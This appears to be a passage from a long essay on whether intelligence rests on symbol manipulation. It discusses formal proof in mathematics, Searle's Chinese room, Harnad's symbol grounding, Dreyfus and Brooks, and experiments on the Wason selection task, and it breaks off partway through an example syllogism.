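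Albert Einstein, a physicist, also replied, writing that words "do not seem to play any role in my mechanism of thought." He thought in "certain signs and more or less clear images," some visual and some muscular, and later had to search "laboriously" for conventional words and signs. Brain scans of mathematicians have since given some support to this separation between mathematics and language.

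Einstein's letter described the essential part of productive thought as "combinatory play" with signs and images. Newell and Simon's symbols do not have to be words or algebra, so his private signs could be symbols in their sense. The letter is therefore weaker evidence against their hypothesis than it may seem.

Simon also proposed an explanation for sudden ideas like Poincaré's in *Scientific Discovery and the Psychology of Problem Solving* (1966). Someone working on a problem keeps the current goals in short-term memory while storing new facts about the problem in long-term memory. During a break, the goals fade but the facts remain. The person then starts again from a broader goal with better information, and may quickly find an approach they had missed while pursuing the old goals. This would explain why breaks help without assuming that anything unusual happens during them. Poincaré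 thought that he had been combining ideas unconsciously. His report fits both explanations, because he could remember only the moment when the idea arrived.

### Why some formulas matter

Brouwer also pointed out that formalism's rules alone do not favour one consistent system over another, since a machine could follow the rules of any of them equally well. He concluded that formalists must leave it to psychologists to explain "why we believe in certain systems of symbolic logic and not in others" (quoted in *Mathematical folklore*, 2026).

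Saunders Mac Lane, an American mathematician who helped found category theory, similarly argued that "strict formalism can't explain which of many formulas matter," because ideas and experience determine the choice (quoted by Santoro and colleagues). An earlier example of this problem is Wang's program, which stored about a thousand theorems in an hour but could not pick out the interesting ones.

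McLarty (2020), in *Mathematics as a love of wisdom*, explains that Mac Lane would also sketch several proofs of a theorem and then single out one that gave the real reason for it. A simple example is the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100. One proof shows that the formula n(n + 1)/2 works for 1, and that if it works for any number, it works for the next. This proof is complete, but somebody has to supply the formula first. Another proof pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on. This gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050, and shows where the formula comes from. A proof checker would accept a formal version of either proof.

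When the physicist Freeman Dyson accused Hilbert of walking into a blind alley by reducing mathematics to formal reasoning, Mac Lane replied that Hilbert had done so for the limited purpose of showing that mathematics is consistent. He added that without this reduction there would have been no Gödel's theorem, no Turing machine "and hence no computers." But Mac Lane rejected the idea that mathematics is an arbitrary formal game, which he called "vulgar formalism," according to O'Donnell (1999), in *The Sources of Certainty in Computation and Formal Systems*. O'Donnell could not find anyone who professed that view in print, but had heard mathematicians express it in conversation and thought they were serious.

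Some mathematicians are friendlier to the comparison with games. In *Truth, Rigor, and Common Sense*, Manin (1995) treats the history of mathematics as a genre of symbolic games. Silicon Reckoner's *The Central Dogma of Mathematical Formalism* accepts the formalist idea of proof as a legitimate personal value and objects only to presenting it as valid for everyone.

William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for his work in geometry and topology, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians want more than correct theorems and that their task is to advance human understanding. He listed several ways to think about a derivative, including as a rule for changing symbols, the slope of a curve, and a speed. The symbolic rule turns x² into 2x. A student can apply it correctly without knowing that the curve has slope 6 at x = 3, or that an object whose position is t²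 is moving at speed 6 when t = 3. Thurston held that these remain different ways of thinking even after a student learns that they agree.

He also described a mistake from early in his career. He proved a series of strong theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers) and wrote them up in a conventional style that relied on background many readers lacked. People soon began to leave the field. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into helping others learn his ways of thinking, and many of them went on to prove theorems of their own.

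Thurston thought mathematics was reliable mainly because people think carefully and critically about ideas, and only secondarily because they check formal arguments. This was an experienced mathematician's judgment about his profession in 1994, when few people checked formal proofs by computer. It is compatible with the checking claim, which is about what checking the symbols can establish, not how often mathematicians do it.

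### Whether an ordinary proof stands for a formal one

Almost all published proofs are informal. They mix words with formulas, skip steps, and rely on the reader's knowledge. Philosophers disagree about how such proofs relate to formal derivations, in which every line follows from earlier lines by a stated rule.

In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), Yehuda Rav imagined a machine that instantly and infallibly reports whether any mathematical statement is true. If proofs served only to establish truth, mathematicians could then give them up. Rav thought losing proofs would be a disaster, because they contain the methods and ideas that make up most mathematical knowledge. His main example was Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Attempts to prove it had produced powerful new methods in number theory, which a "yes" from the machine would not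 have provided. Rav held that a formal derivation also loses a proof's methods and ideas, because it is only a string of symbols.

The thought experiment shows that a verdict is worth less than a proof, but a derivation contains more than a verdict. It may include every step of the original argument, broken into much smaller ones, just as machine code preserves what a program does but is nearly unreadable. The ideas may still be there, though they are hard to recover, partly because of the derivation's length. Wang noted that a more thoroughly formalized proof is generally longer, and that how easily someone follows a proof depends a great deal on their background.

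Jody Azzouni (2004), in *The Derivation-Indicator View of Mathematical Practice*, set out to explain why mathematicians agree about proofs far more than most people agree about arguments. He proposed that an ordinary proof indicates a derivation, which a machine could check. In his account, readers only need to recognize that the derivation exists, without writing it out, and they agree because its existence does not depend on anyone's opinion.

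Rav replied that mathematicians had agreed about proofs for two thousand years before anyone had a formal system. Azzouni can answer that derivations might have existed before people could describe them. Fenner Tanswell (2015) raises a harder objection in *A Problem with the Dependence of Informal Proofs on Formal Proofs*. One informal proof can correspond to many different derivations in different systems, so Azzouni has to explain which derivation the proof indicates and how that derivation could account for the proof's correctness.

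In *Some Thoughts and a Proposal in the Philosophy of Mathematics*, Gaifman tries to formalize the mutilated checkerboard argument, in which each tile covers one black square and one white one. Representing the board only as a set of objects with a list of neighbours obscures why the argument works. It is much better to number the rows and columns from 1 to 8 and call a square even or odd according to the sum of its row and column numbers. Moving to a neighbouring square changes the sum by 1, so a tile always covers one even square and one odd one. The missing corners, (1, 1) and (8, 8), have sums of 2 and 16, so both are even. That leaves 30 even squares and 32 odd ones, which 31 tiles cannot cover.

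Gaifman argues that this version makes the original argument no more certain. People with no training in mathematics find the argument with colours completely convincing, but it takes some training to see that the version with numbers is a faithful translation. This is a problem for the view that we accept the informal proof because we sense a derivation behind it. But Azzouni could still be right that a proof is correct because a derivation exists, whether or not that is what convinces people.

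In *Reliability of Mathematical Inference*, Jeremy Avigad (2021) keeps the formal standard of correctness and asks how informal proofs can meet it. Derivations are fragile because a single wrong step invalidates them. If a proof had 1,000 steps and a reader had an independent 99.9 percent chance of judging each correctly, the chance of judging them all correctly would be only about 37 percent. Avigad argues that mathematicians do better because they organize their work to withstand mistakes. They divide proofs into lemmas that others can check separately, test claims on examples, and look for other proofs of the same result. A mistake in one line is then usually easy to notice and repair.

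Yacin Hamami (2022), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, explains how a mathematician can judge a large step without breaking it down each time. Someone who reads "n is even, so n² is even" accepts it at once because they once learned that if n = 2k, then n² = 4k² = 2(2k²). They could break each equality down further if asked. On this account, a proof is rigorous if a trained reader could routinely expand every step in this way until each remaining step applied a basic rule of a formal system.

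Avigad's and Hamami's accounts together improve on both sides of the earlier dispute. They agree with Azzouni that correctness depends on a possible derivation, and with Rav that mathematicians understand and judge proofs through larger ideas. But translating a proof "routinely" into a derivation takes a great deal of work, and only people who formalize long proofs can find out how much.

### What researchers see when they watch mathematicians

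Researchers have also observed people doing mathematics, which avoids some of the problems with memoirs. *Seventy Four Minutes of Mathematics* (Pease and Martin, 2012) analysed an online discussion in which volunteers solved a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem was about a line that turns around one point until it hits another, then turns around that one. About a third of the comments concerned examples, a fifth concerned conjectures, and only about one in seven concerned proof. The participants were not all professionals, and a competition problem has a known solution. But they wrote their comments while working, so the comments do not depend on memory, and they show people spending much of their time on what the problem was about.

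Keith Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, studied how mathematicians check other people's proofs, a task in which they might seem especially likely to follow rules about symbols. He watched eight mathematicians judge arguments and then interviewed them. They sometimes reasoned formally or constructed a proof of a doubtful step, but they also used informal arguments and tested claims on particular examples. Although an example cannot prove a general claim, it can expose a false one or help a reader see why a true one holds.

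Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and Weber surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading American departments for *Why and How Mathematicians Read Proofs* (2014). The mathematicians said they commonly read published proofs to gain insight rather than to check correctness, and that they considered the reputations of the author and the journal. They described reviewing a paper for publication as a substantially different activity. These are self-reports of habits, so they share some of the weaknesses of the testimony Hadamard collected, but they come from many more people than the famous anecdotes do.

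In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students as they read short arguments and judged whether the arguments were valid. The students spent a larger share of their time looking at formulas. The mathematicians moved their eyes back and forth between consecutive lines more often, probably to work out the unstated reason why one line followed from another. A formal derivation has no such unstated reasons. The result fits Hamami's account, although eye movements show only where people looked, not what they were thinking.

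In interviews, mathematicians had said that they often skim a proof for its structure before reading it closely. Inglis and Alcock found no sign of this in the same recordings of eye movements. Weber and Mejía-Ramos disputed their analysis and argued that some of the mathematicians had skimmed. The arguments in the experiment were also so short that readers had little reason to skim them. The dispute is a reason to check what mathematicians say about their own habits, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

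Mathematicians can also disagree about whether an argument is valid. Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 of them about an argument that the integral of 1/x is ln x, the natural logarithm, plus a constant. It starts from a formula for the integral of other powers of x:

∫ xᵏ dx = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1) + c, for any k except −1

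As k approaches −1, xᵏ approaches 1/x and the fraction approaches ln x. For x = 2 and k = −0.99, the fraction is about 0.696, while ln 2 is about 0.693. The conclusion is that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant. This is correct for positive x, but the argument relies, without proof, on the limit of the integrals being equal to the integral of the limit, which is not true for every family of functions.

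About a quarter of the mathematicians judged the argument valid and the rest invalid. Most of those who judged it valid still did so after reading an objection raised by other mathematicians. This is awkward for Azzouni, who relied on mathematicians' agreement, but one argument chosen for being doubtful cannot show how often mathematicians disagree.

The disagreement was over how much an informal proof may leave out. It does not count against the checking claim, because that claim is about derivations with every step written down. Someone who formalized this argument would have to derive the missing step about limits from the axioms or from earlier theorems. Otherwise no rule would justify one of the lines, and a checker would reject that line without using the meaning of "integral".

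## Arguments about whether symbols in a machine can mean anything

A program can check a proof about integrals without using the meaning of "integral." Some philosophers and scientists have argued that no program could do more, because its symbols would mean nothing to it however well it handled them. Newell and Simon thought designation answered this objection, since it gives a system access to objects through its expressions. Their critics either denied that this access amounts to meaning or doubted that intelligence needs such symbols.

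### Searle's Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. People infer that he didn't eat it, although this isn't in the story, and a program with stored information about restaurants could give the same answer.

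Searle imagined doing such a program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room with piles of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules for matching characters by their shapes. People outside pass in more characters, and he follows the rules and passes other characters back. Unknown to him, he is answering questions about a story, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows:

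1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone or anything that ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese.
3. Therefore, running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The usual answer to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply, which holds that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the piles of paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Similarly, when members of Simon's family each played one component of the Logic Theorist, the group was looking for a proof even though no individual member was.

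Searle replied that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. But the philosopher David Cole pointed out that if somebody asked the memorized program, in Chinese, how tall it is and what it had for breakfast, the answers would reflect memories and opinions that came from the program, not from Searle. If anyone understands the questions, it isn't Searle, so his failure to understand them is poor evidence that nobody does.

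Searle objected that his critics were insisting without argument that the system understands, and that by their standard his stomach might understand too, because one can also describe digestion as information processing. This is a fair complaint against anyone who claims to know that the system understands, but it does not prove that the system fails to understand, as Searle needed to do.

In 1984 Searle argued more generally that programs are purely syntactic, minds have contents, and syntax is not enough for content, so programs are not enough for minds. He was right about syntax on paper. The four-line proof of Proposition 2.01 works equally well whether its letters stand for propositions or for the numbers 0 and 1, so the marks alone don't determine what they mean. But a running computer is also a physical machine, with causes and effects that written rules lack. David Chalmers made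 this point by parodying Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

### Giving the room a body

The robot reply is that if the computer controlled a robot with a camera and arms, its symbol for hamburger could be causally connected to real hamburgers. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this, and the characters still mean nothing to him. He also thought that anyone who made this reply conceded that thinking is more than manipulating symbols.

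Jerry Fodor, who had proposed the formality condition, agreed that running a program is not enough. But he argued that a man sitting in the robot's head might be the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, and that other links could still work, though he admitted that nobody knew which ones. Searle also tests for the wrong thing when he asks whether the person moving the symbols learns what they mean. If meaning comes from a symbol's connection to the world, it doesn't depend on what that person knows. Searle adds that appealing to such connections concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough, but this isn't a problem for Newell and Simon, because they required symbols to designate things.

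Simon replied to Searle in *A Chinese Room that Understands*, an essay with Stuart Eisenstadt that appeared in 2002, after Simon's death. The essay separates two claims. The first is that any program that can pass for a person in written conversation must understand, and Simon and Eisenstadt accepted that Searle had refuted it. The second is that people can program a computer to meet the ordinary criteria for understanding. They considered this claim empirical and the evidence for it overwhelming.

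They compared the man in the room to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unconscious cues from its trainer. They thought that watching the man closely would expose him too, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they did not explain how. On their account, real understanding requires intensions, which are roughly the tests that determine what a word applies to. They argued that some programs had learned such tests by associating words with things detected through sensory stimuli. They added that this is easier to establish for a machine than for a person, because we can see exactly how the machine works.

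Simon and Eisenstadt supported their argument with three programs that they said understood language. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, was unimpressed by this claim because each program covered only part of what understanding involves, but he called them progress. Simon and Eisenstadt's case also depends on their definition of understanding. Searle later tied understanding to consciousness, and someone who agrees with him will not accept translation or answering questions as a test of it.

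The Chinese room is a weaker objection to the physical symbol system hypothesis than its fame suggests. The hypothesis is about the means for intelligent *action*, and Searle's story assumes that a machine could converse flawlessly by operating on shapes alone, which is a strong form of the reasoning claim. He was attacking a further claim, which he attributed to Newell, that the operation of a physical symbol system is the essence of the mental. If Searle is right, that claim is false, but a physical symbol system might still do everything an intelligent person does.

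### Harnad's dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad accepted Searle's conclusion but wanted to know what was missing. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks us to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters, which lead to others. For a person who already speaks English this would be difficult but perhaps possible, since people have deciphered ancient languages with the help of what they knew about the world. For someone with no first language, he thought it would be impossible. The argument is:

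1. A pure symbol system handles its tokens by their arbitrary shapes and connects them only to other tokens.
2. Such connections cannot give a token a meaning unless somebody outside the system supplies one.
3. Our thoughts have meaning without an outside interpreter.
4. Therefore, thinking cannot consist only of manipulating symbols.

Harnad proposed a hybrid system to avoid defining symbols only by other symbols. It first forms internal copies of what its senses receive, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. The system can use these copies to judge whether two sights are alike, but not to decide whether something is a horse, because the shapes of horses blend into those of mules and donkeys. So it also learns which features reliably separate horses from everything it might confuse with them, and attaches the name "horse" to those features. Harnad suggested that a neural network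 could do this learning.

Once "horse" and "stripes" each have such a connection, the system can define new words by combining them:

zebra = horse & stripes

Someone who has seen horses and stripes but never a zebra could recognize one at first sight if told that a zebra is a striped horse. The word "zebra" is connected to the world through the words in its definition.

This works well for zebras but is harder to apply to logic. The sign & in the definition does not stand for anything with a characteristic look, and neither does ~ or ∨. Definitions in *Principia* eventually lead back to signs like these, not to words for things we can see. Harnad could reply that such signs get their meaning from the way they combine grounded words. That is reasonable, but it makes the rules for using a sign a large part of its meaning, which is closer to Wittgenstein's answer to Frege than to a theory based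 on the senses.

Whether designation already solves Harnad's problem depends on how much we expect of it. Harnad took his definition of a symbol system partly from Newell's 1980 paper, but left out designation, the connection to objects that Newell and Simon had included in theirs. His version requires only that somebody could consistently interpret the symbols, so he was attacking something weaker than they had proposed.

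But that definition does not require any symbol to designate something outside the machine. In the list-processing example, the address 20 designated a formula stored in another part of memory. A system could meet all of Newell and Simon's requirements with symbols that designate only its own expressions and processes, much as a Chinese dictionary defines Chinese words only in Chinese. When a symbol does designate an external object, the definition states that the connection exists but does not explain how. Harnad tried to explain how a system could acquire such a connection. He thought this problem was "virtually coextensive with the problem of cognition itself," and that connecting a camera to a finished symbol system would therefore not solve it.

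Language models have since cast doubt on one of Harnad's predictions. He wrote that learning Chinese as a first language would be just as impossible from the whole of Chinese literature as from a dictionary, but programs that learn mainly from enormous collections of text can now converse in fluent Chinese. In *Language Writ Large* (2025), Harnad asked why ChatGPT does so much better than anyone expected of a system without grounding. He suggested that language on that scale contains helpful regularities, partly because the people who produced it had connected their words to the world. Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé likewise argued in 2025 that language models get around the grounding problem rather than solve it, by working with text that people have already given meaning.

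If they are right, grounding matters less to what a machine can do than it seemed to in 1990. Harnad had allowed for this in a footnote, writing that grounding is strictly a problem for theories of the human mind, not for AI in general. But even perfect performance by an ungrounded system would not answer the question that *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) put to Newell and Simon, whether symbols could have meaning for the system itself.

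### Dreyfus on skill

Hubert Dreyfus, who was Searle's colleague at Berkeley, had a different complaint. He doubted that people get through the day by manipulating symbols, whether or not the symbols mean anything. He first attacked AI in a 1965 report called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and extended the attack in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). His central argument goes roughly like this:

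1. A symbolic program applies explicit rules to facts that it has stored as separate items.
2. Which facts matter depends on the situation, and a rule for picking them out would need further rules for applying it, without end.
3. Skilled people respond well to situations all the same.
4. Therefore, skill does not consist in applying rules to stored facts.

A driving instructor, for example, may tell a beginner to change gear at a certain speed. The rule works badly on a steep hill or in heavy traffic, and experienced drivers change gear without consulting it. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart also described a test of the chess master Julio Kaplan in *Mind over Machine* (1986). Kaplan had to add up numbers he heard at about one per second while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move, and he still more than held his own.

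Simon's work on chess suggests an explanation. A master may recognize a familiar pattern of pieces and immediately think of a good move. A production rule can represent this, with the pattern as its condition and the move as its action. Matching the pattern need not take conscious attention, so adding numbers might not interfere with it. Kaplan's games are therefore good evidence against slow, deliberate reasoning at that speed, but not against rules that people apply without noticing.

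The objection that following a rule requires endless further rules can also be answered. The series of rules ends when something acts on them, as does the series of premises that worried Whitehead and Russell. A computer's circuits carry out an instruction without looking up another instruction that explains how.

Dreyfus's argument about relevance was stronger. A chessboard has 64 squares and a fixed set of pieces, so a designer knows in advance what a pattern can contain. Nobody can list everything that might matter on a drive to work, and this is the wider form of the frame problem that still troubles philosophers. But even if Dreyfus was right about people, machines may not need human skill. Chess programs beat the world champion by examining far more positions than any person could. An argument about how people act can count against the claim that symbols are necessary for intelligence,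 but it has little bearing on whether they are sufficient.

### Brooks's robots and the word "symbol"

Rodney Brooks of MIT built robots to show that much intelligent behaviour needs no central symbols. One, Herbert, wandered the laboratory's offices collecting empty soda cans. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks explained that Herbert had no map or plan. Separate modules for moving, finding cans and controlling the arm each reacted to the robot's sensors without sending one another messages.

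Herbert's hand, for example, closed whenever something broke a beam of infrared light between its two fingers, and the arm pulled back whenever the hand had closed. If a person placed a can between the fingers, Herbert took it away just as if it had found the can by itself. Brooks's slogan was that "the world is its own best model," and no part of Herbert had to store the fact that it was holding a can, because the robot could sense this from the state of its hand.

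Brooks reasoned that seeing and moving must be the hard part because evolution took far longer to produce animals that could do them than to produce language and logic afterward. If robots could see and move without central symbols, researchers might reach higher intelligence by adding more modules of the same kind. David Kirsh questioned that step in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991), arguing that much human activity depends on concepts. The robot Herbert could react to a can in front of it, but planning tomorrow's route or obeying a request to leave one person's cans alone requires some way to represent things that are not there.

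In *Situated Action* (1993), Alonso Vera and Simon argued that even robots like Brooks's are symbol systems. Sensors turn events in the world into patterns inside the robot, the patterns stand for those events, and the robot acts on them. On this view, when an object breaks the beam between Herbert's fingers, the resulting signal is a symbol for that object.

A year later, in *Reconstructing Physical Symbol Systems*, David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau objected to empty uses of the word "symbol". Pomerleau had reason to care, because he had built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van using camera images. Its activity depended on the road ahead, so a broad enough definition would count that activity as symbols too.

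Touretzky and Pomerleau were right, and the 1975 lecture supports them. The lecture required a symbol system to be able to build new expressions. Herbert's signal does designate something, but Herbert, like a thermostat, could not build new expressions. Vera and Simon protected the hypothesis by dropping this requirement, which had made the definition interesting.

Newell and Simon's hypothesis is about general intelligence, so a robot that only collects cans is not an exception to it, whether or not its signals count as symbols. A counterexample would be a robot that could do roughly what people do without building expressions out of symbols.

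### Symbols as agreements

Santoro and colleagues hold that a symbol's meaning rests on agreement, a view that comes from Peirce. He contrasted symbols with icons, which resemble what they stand for, as a portrait does, and indices, which are physically connected to what they stand for, as smoke is to fire.

By this standard, many of the disputed examples are not symbols. The thermostat's strip and the signal from Herbert's hand are indices, because they stand for something only through a physical connection. Much of what Newell and Simon called designation also works this way. When a robot stores DOOR SHUT after seeing a closed door, the expression depends on the door as smoke depends on fire. We can read the expression as English, but the robot has no part in the agreement that gives the words their meaning.

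Santoro and colleagues conclude from Peirce's account that no particular machinery guarantees the use of symbols, because symbols depend on agreement, which cannot be installed as a component. They propose judging people, animals and programs by how they behave towards conventions, and they treat symbol use as a matter of degree. A fluent symbol user can learn a convention, invent a new one, and see how changing one symbol affects others. People also change meanings on purpose, as mathematicians did when they extended the word "number" to complex numbers. Santoro and colleagues judged that the language models of 2021 were good at picking up existing conventions but showed little sign of deliberately changing them.

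*Principia* offers a simple test of this kind. Suppose we announce that ∨ now means "exactly one of the two is true," the reading that the axiom (A ∨ A) ⊃ A rules out. A program that only applies the old rules will keep accepting proofs that start from this axiom, while someone who treats the sign as a convention will realize that the axiom must be dropped.

Searle would answer that a program could pass any such test without understanding anything. Santoro and colleagues can accept this and still prefer their criteria, which at least give researchers something to measure. A harder problem is that people can make an agreement only if they already have thoughts about what they are agreeing on. If those thoughts are symbols too, they seem to require another agreement, and so on. Convention explains why the word "horse" stands for horses in English and not in French, but it cannot be the original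 source of all meaning. Harnad's account of how a creature learns to pick out horses is a better candidate for that source.

### What argument alone can settle

Nils Nilsson, who helped create the STRIPS planner, reviewed the criticisms of Newell and Simon's hypothesis in 2007. He sorted them into four groups: that symbols need grounding, that intelligence needs nonsymbolic processing, that the brain is not a computer, and that much apparently intelligent behaviour is mindless. He answered the first by pointing out that Newell and Simon's definition already connects symbols to the world. He conceded most to the second, and expected machines with human-level intelligence to combine symbolic and nonsymbolic processing, a prediction that can be tested only by building them.

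In *The Chinese Room Argument*, Robert Damper thinks one reason that debate was never settled is that Searle left too much for his readers to fill in. Searle claimed to know what it would be like to memorize and run a program that speaks perfect Chinese, but nobody knows, because the feat is so far beyond human ability. Physicists can use well-tested theories to work out what would happen in a thought experiment, but there is no comparable theory of understanding. Damper recalls learning his multiplication tables by rote as a child and feeling that he understood multiplication better the more he used them. He therefore doubts that understanding is as clearly absent from the memorized program as Searle supposed.

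We can still use argument to expose a bad inference. Damper quotes Jack Copeland's example of a clerk who has no taxable assets in Japan, from which it doesn't follow that the clerk's organization has none there. Damper finds the comparison strained, but it shows that a whole can have something its part lacks. We can also use argument to work out what follows from a definition, as Touretzky and Pomerleau did with "symbol," and to show that marks and rules on paper do not determine their own interpretation.

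Psychologists can test whether people rely on meaning when they reason, which Searle's Chinese room thought experiment cannot settle. If people reason by the shape of symbols alone, they should do equally well on two problems with the same logical form, whatever the problems are about. No test based on answers can settle Searle's own question of whether the room understands Chinese, because he stipulated that its answers are the same as a Chinese speaker's.

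## Experiments on how people reason with symbols

Changing what a problem is about can greatly change how well people solve it, even when its logical form stays the same. Psychologists call this a content effect. They have studied it most with the selection task, a puzzle Peter Wason of University College London devised in the 1960s. According to *The nature of thinking, shallow and deep*, he wanted to know whether people look for evidence that could refute a hypothesis.

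### Wason's four cards

An experimenter puts down four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7. The experimenter states the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The participant has to name the cards they must turn over to check the rule.

Let p mean that a card has a vowel and q that it has an even number. For each card, the rule is p ⊃ q, which is false only when p is true and q is false. Only a card with a vowel and an odd number breaks the rule, so a person has to turn over every card that might have both.

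| Visible side | Possible other side | Could the card break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A | even or odd number | yes, if the number is odd |
| K | even or odd number | no, because K is not a vowel |
| 4 | vowel or consonant | no, because 4 is even |
| 7 | vowel or consonant | yes, if the letter is a vowel |

The answer is A and 7. Of the first 128 students who tried the puzzle, five got it right, according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*. Forty-six percent chose A and 4, and 33 percent chose A alone.

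Choosing 4 would make sense if the rule also meant that every even number has a vowel behind it. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that very few people answered completely correctly even after Wason tried to remove this misunderstanding with examples and explanations.

Jonathan Evans, another British psychologist, proposed a simpler explanation, that many people pick the cards the rule mentions. He and J. S. Lynch tested this in 1973 by putting "not" into the rule. Suppose the rule is that if there is an A on one side, there is not a 4 on the other. Only a card with both an A and a 4 breaks it, so the cards to turn over are now A and 4. People do much better on rules like this, apparently without reasoning any better, because the cards the rule mentions happen to be the right ones.

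Matching relies on the shapes of symbols, but it isn't a valid rule of inference. The failures on Wason's original task therefore show that most people did not apply the logic of p ⊃ q, but they don't show that people were thinking about meaning. The evidence about meaning comes from versions of the task that change what the rule is about.

### Underage drinkers

In the early 1970s, British researchers found that people did far better when the rule was about train and car journeys or the postage on envelopes. According to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*, Richard Griggs and James Cox of the University of Florida could not reproduce either result with American students. They suspected that the British participants had remembered the answer from experience, since the British post office charged less for unsealed letters.

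In 1982 Griggs and Cox tested Florida students on a rule they knew well, that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age. The students imagined they were police officers in a bar. Each card stood for a customer, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the visible sides were a beer, a Coke, 22 and 16. To check the rule, the students had to turn over the beer and 16 cards, which correspond to A and 7. About three quarters of the 40 students got this right, but none of them solved a version with letters and numbers. Nautilus describes both puzzles as the same basic challenge, to see whether anyone has broken a rule of the form "if P then Q."

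Specific memories can't be the whole explanation, because people can do well with rules they have never seen before. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak argued in 1985 that people learn general rules for permission from everyday life. One is that anyone who takes an action must meet a condition. Another is that anyone who has not met the condition must not take the action. The second rule directs attention to the 16-year-old. Cheng and Holyoak gave students a problem using a permission rule with almost no content, "If one is to take action 'A,' then one must first satisfy precondition 'P.'" They reported that 61 percent solved the problem, compared with 19 percent for a card problem. Later experiments by Sherri Jackson and Griggs suggested that part of this success came from the wording of the cards, which stated outright that somebody "has not" met the condition.

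Leda Cosmides proposed in 1989 that evolution had given people a more specialized ability to detect cheaters, who take a benefit without meeting its requirement. In one of her stories, a man on an island who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. Students who read that the root was a prized privilege mostly looked for men without tattoos who ate it. Cosmides then reversed the rule, so that a man with a tattoo eats cassava root. Logically, students should then have checked tattooed men and men who ate something else, but about two thirds still looked for untattooed men eating cassava.

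The reversed rule is strong evidence that people were not simply applying p ⊃ q, but Cosmides's explanation is too narrow. Ken Manktelow and David Over found in 1990 that people also do well with the rule that anyone who clears up spilt blood must wear rubber gloves, even though breaking this rule is not cheating. Cheng and Holyoak's theory explains this result more easily, but defenders of Cosmides's approach answered that people may have another specialized ability for avoiding danger.

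Both theories support the conclusion in Psychology in Action that people use knowledge more general than particular memories but less general than formal logic. They count against the idea that people reason only from logical form. But Cheng and Holyoak's permission rules are production rules, the condition-and-action pairs that Newell and Simon used, so a physical symbol system could easily follow them.

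### Whether the two puzzles have the same form

Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen, who brought formal logic to the psychology of reasoning, questioned the assumption behind these comparisons. In *Human Reasoning and Cognitive Science* (2008), they argued that people have to work out what a sentence means in its context before they can reason from it. Someone can reason well from a reading that the experimenter did not intend.

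The rule about vowels is a claim that might be false, and an odd number behind A would refute it. So some students who talked through the task with an experimenter did not see why they should also choose 7. But the instructions required them to choose all the cards before seeing what was behind any of them. Other students wondered whether one card that broke the rule would refute it or only be an exception.

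The police officer in the bar faces none of these difficulties. A 16-year-old with a beer breaks the law but does not make it false, and the officer can judge each customer separately. Stenning and van Lambalgen concluded that the two puzzles have different logical forms even though both sentences contain "if." When they changed the instructions to remove some of the obstacles, more people solved the abstract version, but most still failed.

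An experiment by Ruth Byrne in 1989 provides a clearer example of the same idea. Byrne gave people two statements:

- If she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library.
- She has an essay to write.

Ninety-six percent concluded that she will study late, an inference called detachment. Byrne then gave other people the same statements and a third, that if the library stays open, she will study late in the library. Only 38 percent of them drew the conclusion. In classical logic the extra statement should make no difference, because adding a premise never makes a valid inference invalid.

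Stenning and van Lambalgen explained that people read "if X then Y" as "if X and nothing unusual gets in the way, then Y." The extra statement reminds them that the library might be closed. On this reading they are right to hesitate, and Stenning and van Lambalgen wrote formal rules that give the same answers as people do. McCarthy and others had used similar rules in AI for reasoning about ordinary events, such as a loaded gun staying loaded. *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm* suggests that the main brain areas in studies of deduction support this kind of reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion.

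This reply weakens the selection task as evidence against formal reasoning, since the subject matter was not quite the only thing that changed. But it does not show that people reason by shape alone. People needed to know about libraries to choose their reading of the sentence, because the shape of "if" did not determine it. The reply also risks letting researchers explain any answer by inventing a suitable reading. Stenning and van Lambalgen partly avoided this by recording what people said about their difficulties and by testing changes to the instructions.

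### Believing the conclusion

Psychologists have found content effects with simpler arguments too. A syllogism is an argument with two premises about "all," "some" or "no" members of a group. Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard (1983) told students to assume that the premises were true and to accept a conclusion only if it had to follow. One of their syllogisms was:

No addictive things are inexpensive.
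Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
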